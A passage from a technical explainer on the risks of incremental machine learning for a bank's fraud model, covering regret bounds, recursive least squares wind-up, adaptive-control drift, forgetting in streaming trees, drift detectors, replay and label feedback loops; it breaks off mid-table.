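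Averaging partly solves this problem. The library can report the average of the weights over all updates since averaging began, instead of the latest weights, and its developers found that the learning rate can then be larger and even constant. The average smooths the noise, but it includes old weights, so the reported model again reacts slowly to change.

### What partial_fit leaves to the user

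A call to `partial_fit` makes one pass over the events it receives. Scikit-learn's developers do not promise that one call minimizes the loss, and they leave convergence, early stopping and learning-rate adjustments to the user. A bank that calls the method after every payment must therefore write its own test for whether the loss is still under control.

Calling `fit` instead of `partial_fit` in a live loop is dangerous. By default, `fit` erases the previous solution and resets the event counter, so a single mistaken call can replace months of learning with a model trained only on the data passed in that call.

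The first call to `partial_fit` must also list every class the model will ever predict. For a problem with more than two classes, the model keeps a separate set of weights for each one. If the bank starts with "genuine", "stolen card" and "account takeover" and later wants to label refund scams, the model has no weights for that class. The bank can declare spare classes in advance, since the early data need not contain examples of every class. But until real examples of a spare class arrive, every event trains the model not to predict it. Under the default schedule, the steps may by then be too small to undo that training quickly.

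### The order of events

The same events in a different order produce a different model. The developers of scikit-learn advise users to shuffle the training data, but a live system can do this only by holding events back.

The size of the effect depends on the learning rate. For example, suppose the single-number estimate starts at 10%, has a constant learning rate of 0.01 and is updated on 1,000 payments, 100 of them fraudulent. If the labels arrive well mixed, the estimate stays near 10%. If all the frauds come first, it rises to 67% and then falls to 0.008% after the 900 genuine payments. If the frauds come last, it ends at 63%.

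A bank could realistically see this ordering, because its fraud labels usually arrive before its labels for genuine transactions. A leaf in a Hoeffding tree would end up with the same counts in any order, as long as it did not split while the events were arriving.

### What the regret guarantee covers

Partial-fit models do have a mathematical guarantee, and it holds for any sequence of events. In the setting that Zinkevich (2003), in *Online Convex Programming and Generalized Infinitesimal Gradient Ascent*, introduced, a learner must commit to its weights before it sees the loss they will cause. Regret is the learner's total loss minus the total loss of the best single set of weights, chosen afterwards by someone who knows every event:

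regret = Σ fₜ(wₜ) − min over w of Σ fₜ(w)

Here fₜ(w) is the loss of weights w on event t. The loss must be convex, which means roughly bowl-shaped, so that any local minimum is also a global minimum. Logistic regression has a convex loss, and *Less Regret via Online Conditioning* (2010) describes sequential prediction with models of its type as an important special case of this setting.

Zinkevich's algorithm, online gradient descent, is the update from the worked event with one addition. If a step takes the weights outside an allowed region, the learner moves them to the nearest point inside it, which mathematicians call projection. Let D be the largest distance between two points of the region and G the length of the longest possible gradient. With the learning rate D/(G√t), the textbook *Introduction to Online Convex Optimization* (2019) gives the bound after T events as

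regret ≤ 1.5 · G · D · √T

The proof tracks the distance between the learner's weights and the best fixed weights. Whenever the learner loses more than the best weights on an event, its step brings it closer to them, apart from an overshoot of limited size. The distance can't fall below zero, so the learner's total excess loss is limited by the initial distance and the overshoots. The initial distance contributes at most 0.5·G·D·√T to the bound and the overshoots at most G·D·√T. With a constant learning rate η, the limit on each overshoot stays the same, and the bound on average regret never drops below ηG²/2.

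With D = 10, G = 1 and T = 10,000, the total is 1,500, or an average excess loss of 0.15 per event. That is far more than the entire average log loss of a useless model that gave every payment a 0.1% chance of fraud, which would be about 0.008 at the bank's overall fraud rate. The bound falls to that level only after about 3.6 million events. Unscaled inputs of 100 raise G, and therefore the bound, a hundredfold.

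The textbook also proves that no algorithm can do much better in general, because every algorithm has a worst-case regret of the order of D·G·√T. With regularisation, a schedule like scikit-learn's default has a bound that grows only with the logarithm of T. But its constant is G²/(2α), which is 5,000 at the default α, so after a million events this bound is still 0.074 per event, compared with 0.015 for the ordinary bound.

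The bound also leaves out most of what matters for safety.

It is a sum, so it does not limit the loss on any one event. In the example, if the allowed region is centred on zero and inputs have a length of at most 1, the log loss on one event can reach about 5. An excess of 1,500 could come from about 300 confident mistakes among 10,000 payments, with perfect predictions on the rest.

Errors on rare groups can go unnoticed in this total, as they can in an accuracy score. About ten of those 10,000 payments would be frauds. Missing all of them with full confidence would add at most 50 to the total, which the bound allows to reach 1,500.

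Regret compares the learner with the best fixed set of weights for the whole period. If fraudsters change their methods halfway through, even the best fixed weights may be mediocre in both halves, and low regret then means only that the learner did not do much worse than those weights.

In a closed loop, where the model's decisions influence the events that follow, the bound still holds arithmetically but is less useful. It compares the model with the best fixed model on the events that happened, and a different model in charge might have produced different events. The bound also requires the full loss function after each event, as Flaxman, Kalai and McMahan (2004) make clear in *Online convex optimization in the bandit setting*. When the bank declines a payment, it may never learn whether the payment was genuine.

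The textbook also shows that refitting the model perfectly after every event can leave it unstable. Suppose the model is a single number x between −1 and 1, and the learner always picks the value that would have been best so far. If the loss is x/2 on the first event and then alternates between −x and x, the learner's choice keeps jumping between −1 and 1 and is wrong on every event after the first. Choosing 0 throughout would give zero loss. Regularisation fixes this by making the model move less after each event.

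### Wind-up in recursive least squares

Some partial-fit models set their own step size. Recursive least squares, a standard method in engineering, fits a linear model exactly to all the data so far and updates the fit with each event. To follow a changing world, engineers add a forgetting factor λ slightly below 1, which multiplies the influence of every past event by λ each time a new one arrives. How fast that makes old events fade is a matter for the next section. The danger here lies in the gain, the quantity P that sets how strongly the next event moves the weights. With one feature x, the two updates are

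P ← P / (λ + P x²)

w ← w + P x (y − w x)

An event with a large x is informative and shrinks P, while forgetting makes P grow. If x is always 1 and λ = 0.99, the two effects balance at P = 0.01, so each event moves the weight 1% of the way towards fitting that event perfectly.

Suppose the feature is 0 for 500 events. These events carry no information about the weight, so it doesn't change, but P grows by a factor of 1/0.99 each time. Since 0.99⁻⁵⁰⁰ is about 152, P rises from 0.01 to 1.52. When the next event with x = 1 arrives, P becomes 1.52/(0.99 + 1.52) = 0.61, and the weight moves 61% of the way to fitting that event. If the weight was correctly at 0.2 and the event is mislabelled as 1, the weight jumps to 0.69, whereas in normal operation it would have moved to 0.208.

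Engineers call this wind-up. With many features, the gain grows only for those that the recent data do not exercise. In the bank's model, a feature that marks payments from one small country could easily be 0 for 500 payments in a row, which takes 43 seconds. *Recursive Least Squares with Variable-Direction Forgetting* (Goel, Bruce and Bernstein, 2020) puts the usual values of λ between 0.99 and 0.9999, found by trial and error. At 0.9999, the same growth takes about 50,000 payments, a little over an hour. At 0.99, about 71,000 empty events would make P too large for double-precision arithmetic to hold.

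The protection against wind-up is persistent excitation, a requirement on the inputs. In every stretch of N + 1 events, for some fixed N, each direction in the space of features must receive at least a set minimum of variation:

α I ≤ Σ xᵢ xᵢᵀ ≤ β I

The sum runs over the stretch, I is the identity matrix, and α and β are positive constants (this α is unrelated to regularisation). Johnstone, Johnson and colleagues proved in *Exponential convergence of recursive least squares with exponential forgetting factor* that the estimate converges exponentially fast under this condition, and that the condition is virtually necessary. No one can guarantee the condition for card payments, because payments in whole categories can stop overnight.

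Wind-up is also hard to detect from prediction errors. Goel and colleagues prove that, for data without noise, the prediction error goes to zero whether or not the inputs are persistently exciting. In one of their examples, two different inputs lead to perfect predictions with two different sets of weights, both wrong. A monitor that tracks only errors would therefore miss the growing gain. Goel and colleagues suggest watching the condition number of P, the ratio of its largest to its smallest gain. If it keeps rising without limit, some part of the model has stopped receiving information.

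Setting λ to 1 removes wind-up, but the gain then falls towards zero for every feature the data exercise and the model stops learning, as it does with a falling learning rate. Goel and colleagues instead propose forgetting only in the directions where new information arrives.

Wind-up is still an open research problem. Tsuruhara and Ito (2025), in *Discrete-time Two-Layered Forgetting RLS Identification under Finite Excitation*, argue that this kind of directional forgetting may never reach the true weights, even when the inputs are rich enough. Another remedy, resetting the gain when it grows too large, converges slowly and depends on a threshold that is hard to choose. Their method runs least squares on a stored summary of past inputs, so it needs only one informative period. They prove that it is stable and test it in simulations, but they assume that the true weights never change. If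 the relation between country and fraud changed while no payments came from that country, the stored summary would still describe the old relation.

Rounding errors also accumulate in the gain. In *On the Numerical Stability and Accuracy of the Conventional Recursive Least Squares Algorithm*, Liavas and Regalia (1999) derived the arithmetic precision needed to keep the method stable, which depends on the forgetting factor and on how unevenly the information is spread. Wind-up makes that spread more uneven.

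### Parameter drift and bursting in adaptive control

Control engineers met this failure decades ago. An adaptive controller adjusts its own parameters while it runs a machine, much as a per-event learner adjusts its weights. A very simple one raises its gain k whenever the machine is off target by some measured error e:

k ← k + 0.1 e²

Suppose the machine is exactly on target but the sensor has a constant offset of 0.05. The controller adds 0.00025 to k at every step, and since a square is never negative, k never comes down. After a million steps it has risen by 250, although the machine has not changed. Engineers call this parameter drift. A high gain makes the controller react too strongly to tiny errors, and eventually it excites vibrations or runs into delays that the designers left out of their model.

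In the early 1980s Charles Rohrs and colleagues at MIT showed that adaptive controllers with published stability proofs could become unstable when the machine they controlled had fast dynamics that the proofs ignored, even minor ones. A small persistent disturbance was enough to start the drift toward instability.

Brian Anderson analysed bursting, a cycle in adaptive control, in 1985. While the controller keeps the machine steadily on target, the machine produces no informative data, so the controller's parameters drift. Eventually they drift far enough that the machine starts to oscillate. The oscillation produces informative data, the controller corrects its parameters, and the machine settles until the next burst. Goel and colleagues also note that adaptive control needs persistent excitation to avoid bursting.

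An adaptive controller played a part in a fatal accident on 15 November 1967. NASA and the US Air Force flew three X-15 rocket planes in the 1960s, and only one had an adaptive flight control system. That aircraft went out of control at 230,000 feet, near Mach 5, and its pilot, Major Michael J. Adams, died (*The X-15 3-65 Accident*). According to NASA's *A Comprehensive Analysis of the X-15 Flight 3-65 Accident*, it is the only aerospace accident to have killed a crew member on a vehicle with adaptive flight control.

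NASA states in *50 Years Later, the X-15 Is Still a Platform for Knowledge* that the control system contributed to the accident, but traces the start to an electrical anomaly in an onboard experiment. The accident is therefore weak evidence about parameter drift, because the trouble began outside the controller. NASA did not abandon adaptive control, and fifty years later its baseline design for the Space Launch System rocket included an adaptive controller that borrows concepts from the X-15.

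### Dead zones, projection and leakage

Control theory has three standard answers to parameter drift, and partial-fit models can use all of them.

A dead zone switches learning off when the error is small. If the controller above ignores errors below 0.1, the sensor offset of 0.05 no longer moves k. The designer has to know roughly how large the noise is, and real errors below the threshold are never corrected. Some of scikit-learn's loss functions have a dead zone built in. The hinge loss, the default for its SGDClassifier, updates the weights only when an event falls on the wrong side of the decision boundary or inside the margin, though regularisation can still change them after other events.

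Projection, which Zinkevich's algorithm also uses, keeps a parameter within set limits. If the designer limits k to 10, the drifting controller reaches the limit after 40,000 steps and stays there. This limits the damage but doesn't stop k from drifting within the limit, so it works only if every value in that range is tolerable. The update rule that scikit-learn documents has no projection step, so a bank that wants limits on its weights has to impose them itself after each event.

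Leakage, which Petros Ioannou and Petar Kokotovic proposed in the 1980s, makes the parameter decay a little at every step. If k shrinks by a thousandth at each step, it settles at 0.25, where the decay cancels the false increase from the sensor. In a partial-fit model, leakage is regularisation, which slowly pulls the parameters towards zero. It did nothing to stop the jump in the worked event, but it suits drift much better because drift is also slow.

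The drawback of leakage is that it also shrinks parameters that are already correct. If the correct value of k is 2 and the machine runs quietly for a while, k halves in about 700 steps. The machine then goes off target and k has to climb back, which is another small burst. In the bank's model, the weight used to recognise a rare kind of fraud decays in the same way while no fraud of that kind arrives.

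## What incremental learners forget and how they replace old knowledge

Regularisation is only one way a per-event learner can lose what it learned about rare events. A partial-fit model with a constant learning rate slightly reduces the influence of every old event with each new one. A basic Hoeffding tree never reduces the weight of its counts, but each split creates new leaves with empty statistics. A neural network overwrites weights shared by many kinds of input, and after long training it may also lose the ability to learn.

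Some forgetting is useful, because last year's fraud patterns can mislead a model about this year's. But incremental learners discard knowledge according to its age or its effect on average error, and neither reflects how dangerous the forgotten cases were.

### Fading memory in partial-fit models

The running estimate of a fraud share is the simplest example of this forgetting. Each new label moves the estimate a fraction η of the way towards that label and multiplies the influence of every earlier event by 1 − η. After k more events, an event keeps (1 − η)ᵏ of its original weight. At η = 0.01, an event 1,000 steps old keeps about 0.004%. The bank's model takes 1,000 steps in less than a minute and a half.

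All these shares add up to 1/η, which roughly measures how many events the estimate rests on. With one fraud in a thousand payments, the bank's model remembers very few frauds:

| Learning rate | Time for an event to lose half its weight | Payments in memory | Frauds among them |
|---|---|---|---|
| 0.01 | 69 payments, 6 seconds | 100 | 0.1 |
| 0.001 | 693 payments, 1 minute | 1,000 | 1 |
| 0.0001 | 6,931 payments, 10 minutes | 10,000 | 10 |

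The forgetting factor λ in recursive least squares has the same effect, with 1 − λ in place of η. At the usual values of λ, an old event loses half its influence after 69 to 6,931 newer events.

In a model with many features, the effects of past events fade unevenly. A weight changes only when its feature is present, apart from slow shrinkage by regularisation, so the weight for payments from one small country stays nearly the same while no such payments arrive. But most frauds share their features with many genuine payments. If ten frauds raise the weight on "bought abroad?", every genuine payment made abroad afterwards lowers it again, so the model can forget that kind of fraud when many customers go on holiday.

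### Split amnesia in Hoeffding trees

A leaf that never splits retains all its old counts, which can make it slow to adapt. If 1,000 genuine payments have reached a leaf and every later one is fraudulent, the leaf keeps predicting "genuine" until the frauds outnumber the genuine payments.

A split removes that history. The leaf from the earlier example had counted 36 of its 40 frauds abroad and 26 of them at night, but not how many were both. When the leaf splits on "bought abroad?", the learner has already discarded the payments, so it cannot fill in the night-time counts for the new "abroad" leaf and sets the new table to zero. The MOA software does pass on the class totals, so the new leaf can predict at once from its 36 frauds and 44 genuine payments. But the learner cannot evaluate further splits there until new payments have filled the table.

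Manapragada and colleagues call this effect amnesia. To test it, they built an "eidetic" tree that avoids it by keeping every event and using the stored events to fill the tables of new leaves. They ran this tree and an ordinary one on synthetic streams with five classes and five attributes, and after 150,000 events they changed the correct class for every combination of attribute values. The ordinary tree recovered far faster because the old concept still dominated the eidetic tree's counts.

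They also found a second, unintended way for the tree to forget. Splitting again on an attribute already used higher up the branch has a gain of exactly zero, because every event at the leaf has the same value for it. Under concept drift, however, MOA's calculation can produce negative gains for the other attributes, so the useless split ranks first. The tree then creates a single new leaf with an empty table. Allowing these splits lowered the error on 24 of 32 drifting streams and raised it on none. On one of the simplest streams the error fell from 35.4% to 0.3%, but on the most complex it fell only from 46.5% to 46.4%.

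These experiments are good evidence that forgetting helps after an abrupt change that affects everything. But they measured average error over the whole stream, so they provide little evidence about whether the tree still recognises something that last appeared long ago.

### Losing a whole class

Korycki and Krawczyk (2021), in *Streaming Decision Trees for Lifelong Learning*, studied the case in which classes arrive one after another and the model has to remember all of them. They found that Hoeffding trees failed to keep the earlier classes, traced the problem to the leaves, and added a rough estimate of each class's attributes, built from earlier statistics and the current class proportions. Even this significantly improved the trees and stopped them from forgetting classes that did not reappear for a long time, or ever.

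The bank's fraud types behave like such classes. If refund scams stop for a year while the tree keeps splitting, the new leaves will contain no examples of them.

In *MIST*, Pham, Nguyen-Lam and colleagues (2026) measured how splitting a leaf affects accuracy. Their learner processes each event once and stores none, and new classes appear over time. They tested it just before and just after every split on the same set of up to 3,000 held-out examples, drawn from all the classes so far. Without knowledge transfer to the new leaves, accuracy fell from 84–100% to 0–29% on six streams. With transfer, it changed by at most 0.6 percentage points.

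The transfer gives each new leaf a discounted copy of what its parent had learned. For the bank's split on "bought abroad?", it would work like this:

1. The learner looks up the parent's class totals for payments abroad, 36 frauds and 44 genuine.
2. It multiplies them by a discount, 0.6 by default, and starts the new leaf with 21.6 frauds and 26.4 genuine payments.
3. It assumes that, within each class, the other attributes do not depend on the split. Since 65% of all frauds in the parent happened at night, it gives the new leaf the same share.
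4. New payments add to these borrowed counts and gradually outweigh them.

The collapse to below 29% overstates the danger for trees that pass on class totals, as MOA's do, because the leaves in that comparison had nothing to predict from. Removing the transfer lowered MIST's final accuracy, averaged over ten datasets, from 82.3% to 74.4%, which is still a substantial drop.

Much of MIST's resistance to forgetting comes from splitting rarely. Its average forgetting score, which reflects accuracy lost on earlier classes, was 0.05, compared with 0.36 for the standard Hoeffding tree. An older tree with a similarly strict split test but no transfer had already achieved 0.09. In one set of runs on six real datasets, MIST made no splits on three and averaged fewer than two on each of the others. A tree that does not split avoids split amnesia, but it learns little more than a single leaf could.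 A simple method that fits one bell curve to each class, with no tree, was more accurate on average than MIST and forgot less.

Inheritance can also reduce accuracy when a new leaf receives payments that differ from its parent's, because the inherited statistics are then wrong. In a test designed to create this mismatch, accuracy was 93.5% with a discount of 0.2 and 86.4% when the leaf inherited everything.

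### Overwriting and loss of plasticity in neural networks

In a neural network, a single weight affects the output for many kinds of input. Training on one kind changes weights that others depend on, and since the late 1980s researchers have called the resulting loss of earlier learning catastrophic forgetting. A tree avoids part of this problem because each event changes only the statistics along its own path.

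Some methods try to limit forgetting by identifying the weights that mattered for earlier tasks and penalising changes to them. Pham and colleagues note that these methods work for short sequences of tasks but degrade sharply on endless streams, because a single penalty cannot protect an unlimited number of old classes.

Networks can also lose plasticity, the ability to learn new things. Dohare and colleagues showed this in *Loss of plasticity in deep continual learning* (Nature, 2024) by training networks on long sequences of tasks. In one sequence, each task was to tell apart a new pair of image classes. Accuracy on a new pair fell from about 89% early in the sequence to about 77% by the 2,000th task, roughly what a linear model achieves. Their remedy, continual backpropagation, repeatedly resets a small fraction of the least-used units to new random values.

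Later in 2024, Elsayed, Vasan and Mahmood showed in *Streaming Deep Reinforcement Learning Finally Works* that deep networks could learn simulated robot control and Atari games from one event at a time, without storing past events. Earlier attempts had been unstable. A linear partial-fit model has no hidden units that can stop learning, so it keeps its plasticity as long as its learning rate stays constant.

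### How change detectors work

A learner with fading memory forgets at a fixed rate. Many stream learners instead discard old knowledge only when a change detector signals that their errors have changed.

DDM, the Drift Detection Method, which João Gama and colleagues proposed in 2004, treats a rising error rate as a sign of drift:

1. After event i, it updates the model's error rate p and the standard deviation of that rate, s = √(p(1 − p)/i).
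2. It stores the values of p and s from the moment when p + s was lowest, as p_min and s_min.
3. If p + s reaches p_min + 2·s_min, it issues a warning, and the learner starts collecting events.
4. If p + s reaches p_min + 3·s_min, it signals drift. The learner replaces the model with one trained on the events since the warning.

DDM averages over everything since its last reset, so it reacts slowly after a long stable period. Suppose the bank's model made 1,400 mistakes in its first million payments, and a new kind of fraud then adds 100 missed frauds to every further million. DDM signals drift only if p + s reaches 0.1512%. The running error rate p rises towards 0.15% while s shrinks, so the sum peaks at about 0.1504%. Apart from chance fluctuations, DDM gives a warning after about two million payments in total but never signals drift, although the bank misses 100 more frauds every day.

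ADWIN, short for adaptive windowing, was introduced by Albert Bifet and Ricard Gavaldà in 2007. It keeps a window of recent errors and chooses the window's length itself:

1. It adds each new result to the window, 1 for a mistake and 0 for a correct answer.
2. It cuts the window into an older and a newer part, at many different places, and compares the two error rates.
3. If the rates at any cut differ by more than a bound, it signals a change and drops the oldest data.
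4. It repeats the comparison until no cut exceeds the bound.

For n₀ older and n₁ newer events, n in total, the basic bound is

ε = √( ln(4n/δ) / (2m) ), where 1/m = 1/n₀ + 1/n₁

and δ limits the rate of false alarms. With δ at 0.002, suppose the error rate doubles from 10% to 20%. After 1,000 events on each side of the change, ε is 0.12 and ADWIN gives no signal. After 2,000 on each side, ε is 0.09, so it signals a change and starts dropping the older events. To save memory, it stores summaries of blocks of results instead of each one.

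Common software uses a version of the bound that accounts for the variance of the errors, which makes it much tighter when mistakes are rare. Even this version would need several million payments on each side of the change to detect the bank's 100 extra missed frauds per million. ADWIN would therefore detect the new fraud only after days' worth of labels, which arrive weeks late.

Neither detector identifies the cause of a rise in errors. Pham and colleagues tested trees with detectors on streams where new classes kept arriving. The detectors treated each new class as drift, and the trees discarded valid knowledge of the old ones. On a dataset of handwritten digits, one such tree reached 25.0% accuracy with resets on and 61.4% with them off. An attacker can also exploit a detector by imitating drift.

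### Replacement branches and replacement trees

The tree in that test was the Hoeffding Adaptive Tree, which attaches a detector to every node. When a node's detector signals a change, the learner starts growing an alternate subtree beside the existing one, using the events that reach that node. After a set period, it compares the two and replaces the existing subtree with the alternate if the alternate's error is lower, leaving the rest of the tree unchanged.

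Adaptation works well when the data has really changed. On a synthetic stream with three attributes and abrupt drift, Manapragada and colleagues measured an error of 36.5% for a plain Hoeffding tree and 0.4% for the adaptive one.

Manapragada and colleagues also found that the original implementation differed from the published algorithm. According to the published description, an alternate subtree has no influence on predictions until it replaces the old branch. In the implementation, alternates with more than one leaf could already vote while they were growing. When the researchers tested voting on its own and let even the smallest alternates take part, error fell on 26 of 32 streams and rose on six, mostly those with the most complex data. A bank that relied on the published description would be wrong about which parts of its model decide on payments, and some of those parts may exist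 only because of a false alarm.

The Adaptive Random Forest makes replacements at the level of whole trees. Assis and colleagues describe the steps:

1. Each tree in the forest has two detectors, one for warnings and one for drift.
2. A warning starts a new tree, which trains in the background.
3. A drift signal replaces the old tree with the background tree.
4. The forest combines the trees' votes, giving more accurate trees more weight.

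In a forest of 100 equally weighted trees, replacing one tree changes 1% of the votes. This makes a forest much steadier than a single tree, as long as the trees do not all change at once. Assis and colleagues found that detectors on similar trees tend to fire at similar times. They were concerned with trees that split whenever a detector fires, and with the lack of variety this causes early in a stream. But a shared shock, such as a fault in the bank's data feed, could likewise cause most of a forest's trees to be replaced within a short time.

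In *Concept-drifting Data Streams are Time Series*, Read (2018) objects to detecting a change and resetting the model. A reset removes outdated knowledge, but the new tree has little data and is therefore unreliable. Engineers add more trees to average out the unreliability, which takes more computing time. Under long, intensive drift, more sensitive detection leads to more resets and then to still larger ensembles. Read recommends letting a gradient-trained model move continuously from the old concept to the new one, which keeps whatever still applies. This argument is strong when the world changes gradually, but it doesn't help with rare events, which a continuously adapting model gradually forgets.

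### Split revision and sudden drops in accuracy

The algorithm in *Extremely Fast Decision Tree* (EFDT) has no change detector. It splits a leaf as soon as the best test is reliably better than no split, without waiting for it to beat the runner-up, and corrects mistakes later. To do so, it keeps counts at every node, not only at the leaves, and each event updates the counts along its path. At intervals, it checks whether another test at a node would now beat the current one by more than the usual bound. If so, it deletes the subtree below that node, installs the better test and starts the new leaves with empty counts.

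Switching to the better test usually helps in the long run, but at first a few untrained leaves replace a subtree that may have contained hundreds of trained ones. In *Leveraging Plasticity in Incremental Decision Trees*, Heyden, Gomes and colleagues recorded a case in which accuracy fell by almost 50% and took about 30,000 events to recover. At the bank's pace, recovery would take about 43 minutes.

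The data in that case came from a fixed synthetic rule, so the drop was pure model drift, caused by a correct decision to improve the tree. Sudden drops were common even on easy problems in tests on nine kinds of synthetic stream, each repeated 30 times.

Heyden and colleagues built PLASTIC to revise splits without this loss. It relies on the fact that a payment reaches the same leaf whatever the order of the questions on its path. A leaf for "even date, bought abroad" is equivalent to a leaf for "bought abroad, even date". Suppose the root of the bank's tree asks "paid on an even date?" and the learner now prefers "bought abroad?". PLASTIC then does the following:

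1. It separates the subtree into individual branches, each a list of questions and answers ending in a leaf.
2. If a branch does not contain the question "bought abroad?", it adds the question at the end.
3. It moves that question to the top of every branch.
4. It joins the branches together again wherever they begin with the same questions and answers.

The reordered tree at first makes almost the same predictions as the old one. Accuracy can still drop slightly because PLASTIC cuts off the restructured part below a depth of five to limit the running time. PLASTIC also has to reset the counts at the reordered inner nodes, which discards the evidence for future revisions there but keeps the knowledge stored in the leaves.

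The table gives average accuracy over nine synthetic and 14 real streams. Two of the trees in it, EFHAT and PLASTIC-A, grow replacements after detecting a change. EFHAT combines EFDT's early splitting with the Hoeffding Adaptive Tree's subtree swaps, while PLASTIC-A can replace its entire tree.

| Tree | What it does with an outdated part | Synthetic streams | Real streams |
|---|---|---|---|
| Hoeffding tree | Keeps it | 79.7% | 64.8% |
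| EFDT | Deletes it and regrows it | 86.1% | 74.2% |
| EFHAT | Swaps in a better subtree | 86.6% | 76.4% |
| PLASTIC | Reorders it | 86.6% | 76.7% |
| PLASTIC-A | Reorders it, or swaps the whole tree | 86.5% | 77.8% |

These averages hide sudden drops in accuracy. On a stream of simulated digit displays, PLASTIC's average accuracy was only 0.5 points higher than EFDT's, but EFDT fell far behind at some moments. Heyden and colleagues cite safety-critical applications as a case where such temporary drops matter. On ten of the 14 real streams, PLASTIC had fewer and smaller drops than EFDT.

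The real streams are weak evidence for replacing trees. On five of them, a rule that always repeats the previous label scored 99.9% and beat every tree, because long runs of events had the same label. A newly grown tree does well on such data by learning only the current label. On three streams of environmental measurements, two of which lacked such long runs, plain PLASTIC beat the replacement-based EFHAT by up to 6.9 points. Heyden and colleagues suspect that conditions there recur, as day and night do, so a tree that keeps old knowledge has an advantage. They also warn that replacing a tree discards old concepts and hurts performance when those concepts return.

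### Why rare dangerous cases disappear first

A swap depends on average error over a limited period, in which a rare danger may not occur. Suppose one in 10,000 payments reaching a branch is an expensive kind of fraud that the old branch detects and the alternate misses. If the learner compares the two over 2,000 payments, there is about an 82% chance that none of them is such a fraud, and the comparison then doesn't measure the old branch's ability to detect it. Even if one does arrive, the alternate still wins if it makes two fewer mistakes on ordinary payments. The bank then loses its protection against the expensive fraud in exchange for a slightly lower average error.

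Every design above can forget cases that stop appearing. With a constant learning rate, a model gradually forgets a fraud type that has paused. A split creates new leaves with no examples of it, and EFDT can delete the branch that handled it. The model relearns common cases because they return within minutes, but a rare case may take weeks to return, and the model will get the first examples wrong while it waits for their labels.

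Replacing a branch can also be a large, unannounced change. If the branch handles 5% of the bank's payments, the swap can alter up to 50,000 answers a day, starting with the next event. A software company would normally give a change of this size a version number and a description. As published, none of the algorithms above notifies a person or waits for approval before a swap, although the swap is easy to record because it happens at a definite step in the program. Fading is harder to notice because no single event changes much.

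### Replaying stored events and keeping old models

Replay is the most direct remedy for forgetting. The system stores a selection of past events, including the rare ones, and mixes some of them into the training on new events. Storage is cheap for the bank. At one kilobyte per event, 10,000 old frauds take up ten megabytes, and a year of payments takes up about 365 gigabytes.

Replay takes more computation, because replaying ten old events for every new one means eleven times as many updates. It also distorts the class proportions. If the bank replayed one old fraud with every new payment, the fraud share in training would rise from 0.1% to about 50%, and the model would greatly overestimate the risk of ordinary payments unless engineers corrected its scores.

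A larger drawback is that replay gives up the privacy advantage of discarding events. Pham and colleagues avoid storing examples for this reason and mention finance and healthcare as sensitive areas. The objection is weaker for card payments, which banks have to keep for months anyway, than for hospital records or text typed on a phone.

Old events can also become misleading. A purchase pattern that signalled fraud two years ago may now be normal, and replaying it teaches the model an outdated rule. *Class-Incremental Experience Replay for Continual Learning Under Concept Drift* (Korycki and Krawczyk, 2021) proposes a method that stores varied examples of each class and tracks whether old classes have drifted. It updates the memory to keep valid information and drop what is outdated. But it can only track a class that still produces events. If a fraud type has not appeared for two years,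 the bank has to decide without new data whether its old examples still apply.

A system can archive old models instead of storing the events themselves. It saves each replaced branch or tree and can restore it if the old conditions return. Pham and colleagues measured a ten-tree forest at about three megabytes on one dataset, so hourly snapshots for a year would need about 27 gigabytes. Saving a full copy after each of the bank's million daily events would take three terabytes a day, so archives usually keep copies at intervals or only before a swap.

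The difficult part is choosing when to restore an old model. The system needs labelled examples to detect when an archived branch is useful again, and for a rare fraud these are few and arrive late. The bank could instead keep retired branches running in the background and compare their answers with the live model's, but this requires extra computing for every payment. Retired branches whose rules no longer held would also raise false alarms, which staff would have to investigate.

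## How a model's own errors return as training data

Replayed events and archived models help only if the labels they rely on are correct. In a feedback loop, the model's outputs influence the data it later learns from. Some labels then reflect what the model predicted, or what people did about the prediction, so a wrong prediction can return as training data that appears to confirm it.

### From a prediction to a label

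A prediction can affect later labels by four routes, and each one damages the data differently.

| Route | Example at the bank | Effect on the training data |
|---|---|---|
| People follow the model's advice | An analyst sees a high score and marks a genuine payment as fraud | A false "fraud" label |
| An action prevents the predicted outcome | The bank warns a cardholder, who blocks the card before the thieves use it | A dangerous pattern with no fraud attached |
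| Labels exist only for accepted cases | The bank declines a genuine payment, and the customer pays another way | No label at all |
| The model trains on its own predictions | The system treats each prediction as the label because the true one is late | Every mistake becomes a label |

### How errors build up from turn to turn

A simple formula illustrates the danger, though it doesn't describe any real system:

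next error = base error + k × present error

The base error is the share of answers the model would get wrong with clean labels. The factor k is the share of present errors that come back as labels and that the model learns. If k is below 1, the error settles at the base error divided by 1 − k. With a base of 5%:

| k | After 1 turn | After 5 turns | After 10 turns | Settles at |
|---|---|---|---|---|
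| 0.5 | 7.5% | 9.8% | 10.0% | 10% |
| 0.9 | 9.5% | 23.4% | 34.3% | 50% |
| 1 | 10% | 30% | 55% | Never |

If k stays at 1 or more, errors keep rising until every answer is wrong. The factor k can exceed 1 if one false label makes the model misjudge several similar payments. It can also fall as errors rise, because people who notice mistakes stop following the model.

In one turn of the loop, the model makes a prediction, receives its label, updates and predicts again. With nightly retraining, a turn takes at least a day, so ten turns take ten days or more. A partial-fit model with a constant learning rate of 0.001 depends on roughly the last 1,000 payments, and the bank processes that many in 86 seconds. If every label arrives immediately, as when the model supplies its own, ten turns take about 14 minutes. At k = 0.9, the error would rise from 5% to 34% in that time. Slow labels, such as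 cardholders' fraud reports, lengthen each turn.

Nightly retraining leaves time to test each new model, but the test helps only if earlier models' errors have not corrupted its labels. Otherwise the new model may score better because it repeats those errors.

### Simulated loops in intensive care

Adam, Chang and colleagues (2020), in *Hidden Risks of Machine Learning Applied to Healthcare*, simulated doctors who follow a model's advice. They used MIMIC-IV, which holds records from Beth Israel Deaconess Medical Center covering 1996 to 2019. The data included 31,269 intensive-care patients, with 47 features for each. About 10% of the patients died, and the model had to predict which ones.

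The simulation assumes that only wrong predictions of death corrupt the data. If the model wrongly predicts that a patient will die, doctors may choose palliative care, which relieves suffering without treating the illness, and the patient then dies, which makes the prediction look correct. If the model wrongly predicts survival, the patient receives treatment and dies anyway, so the label is still true.

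Each round went as follows:

1. The model made predictions for a new batch of patients.
2. When it wrongly predicted death, a simulated clinician accepted the prediction with probability γ, the level of trust, and the label changed to "died".
3. The model updated itself on the batch.
4. The researchers reset the decision threshold to keep a chosen false positive rate, usually 20%, on the data available for training. This rate is the share of survivors whom the model predicts will die.
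5. They measured the model on separate patients whose labels the loop could not change.

With complete trust (γ = 1), the false positive rate kept rising with each round of updates, and the size of the rise depended heavily on how much clean data the model started with. In one test without threshold resets, the false positive rate of a tree ensemble first trained on 100 patients rose from 5% to 25.4% after 40 new patients. For an ensemble first trained on 1,000 patients, the rate was still 5.1% after 440 new patients.

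The update scheme mattered too:

| Update scheme | Rise in false alarms |
|---|---|
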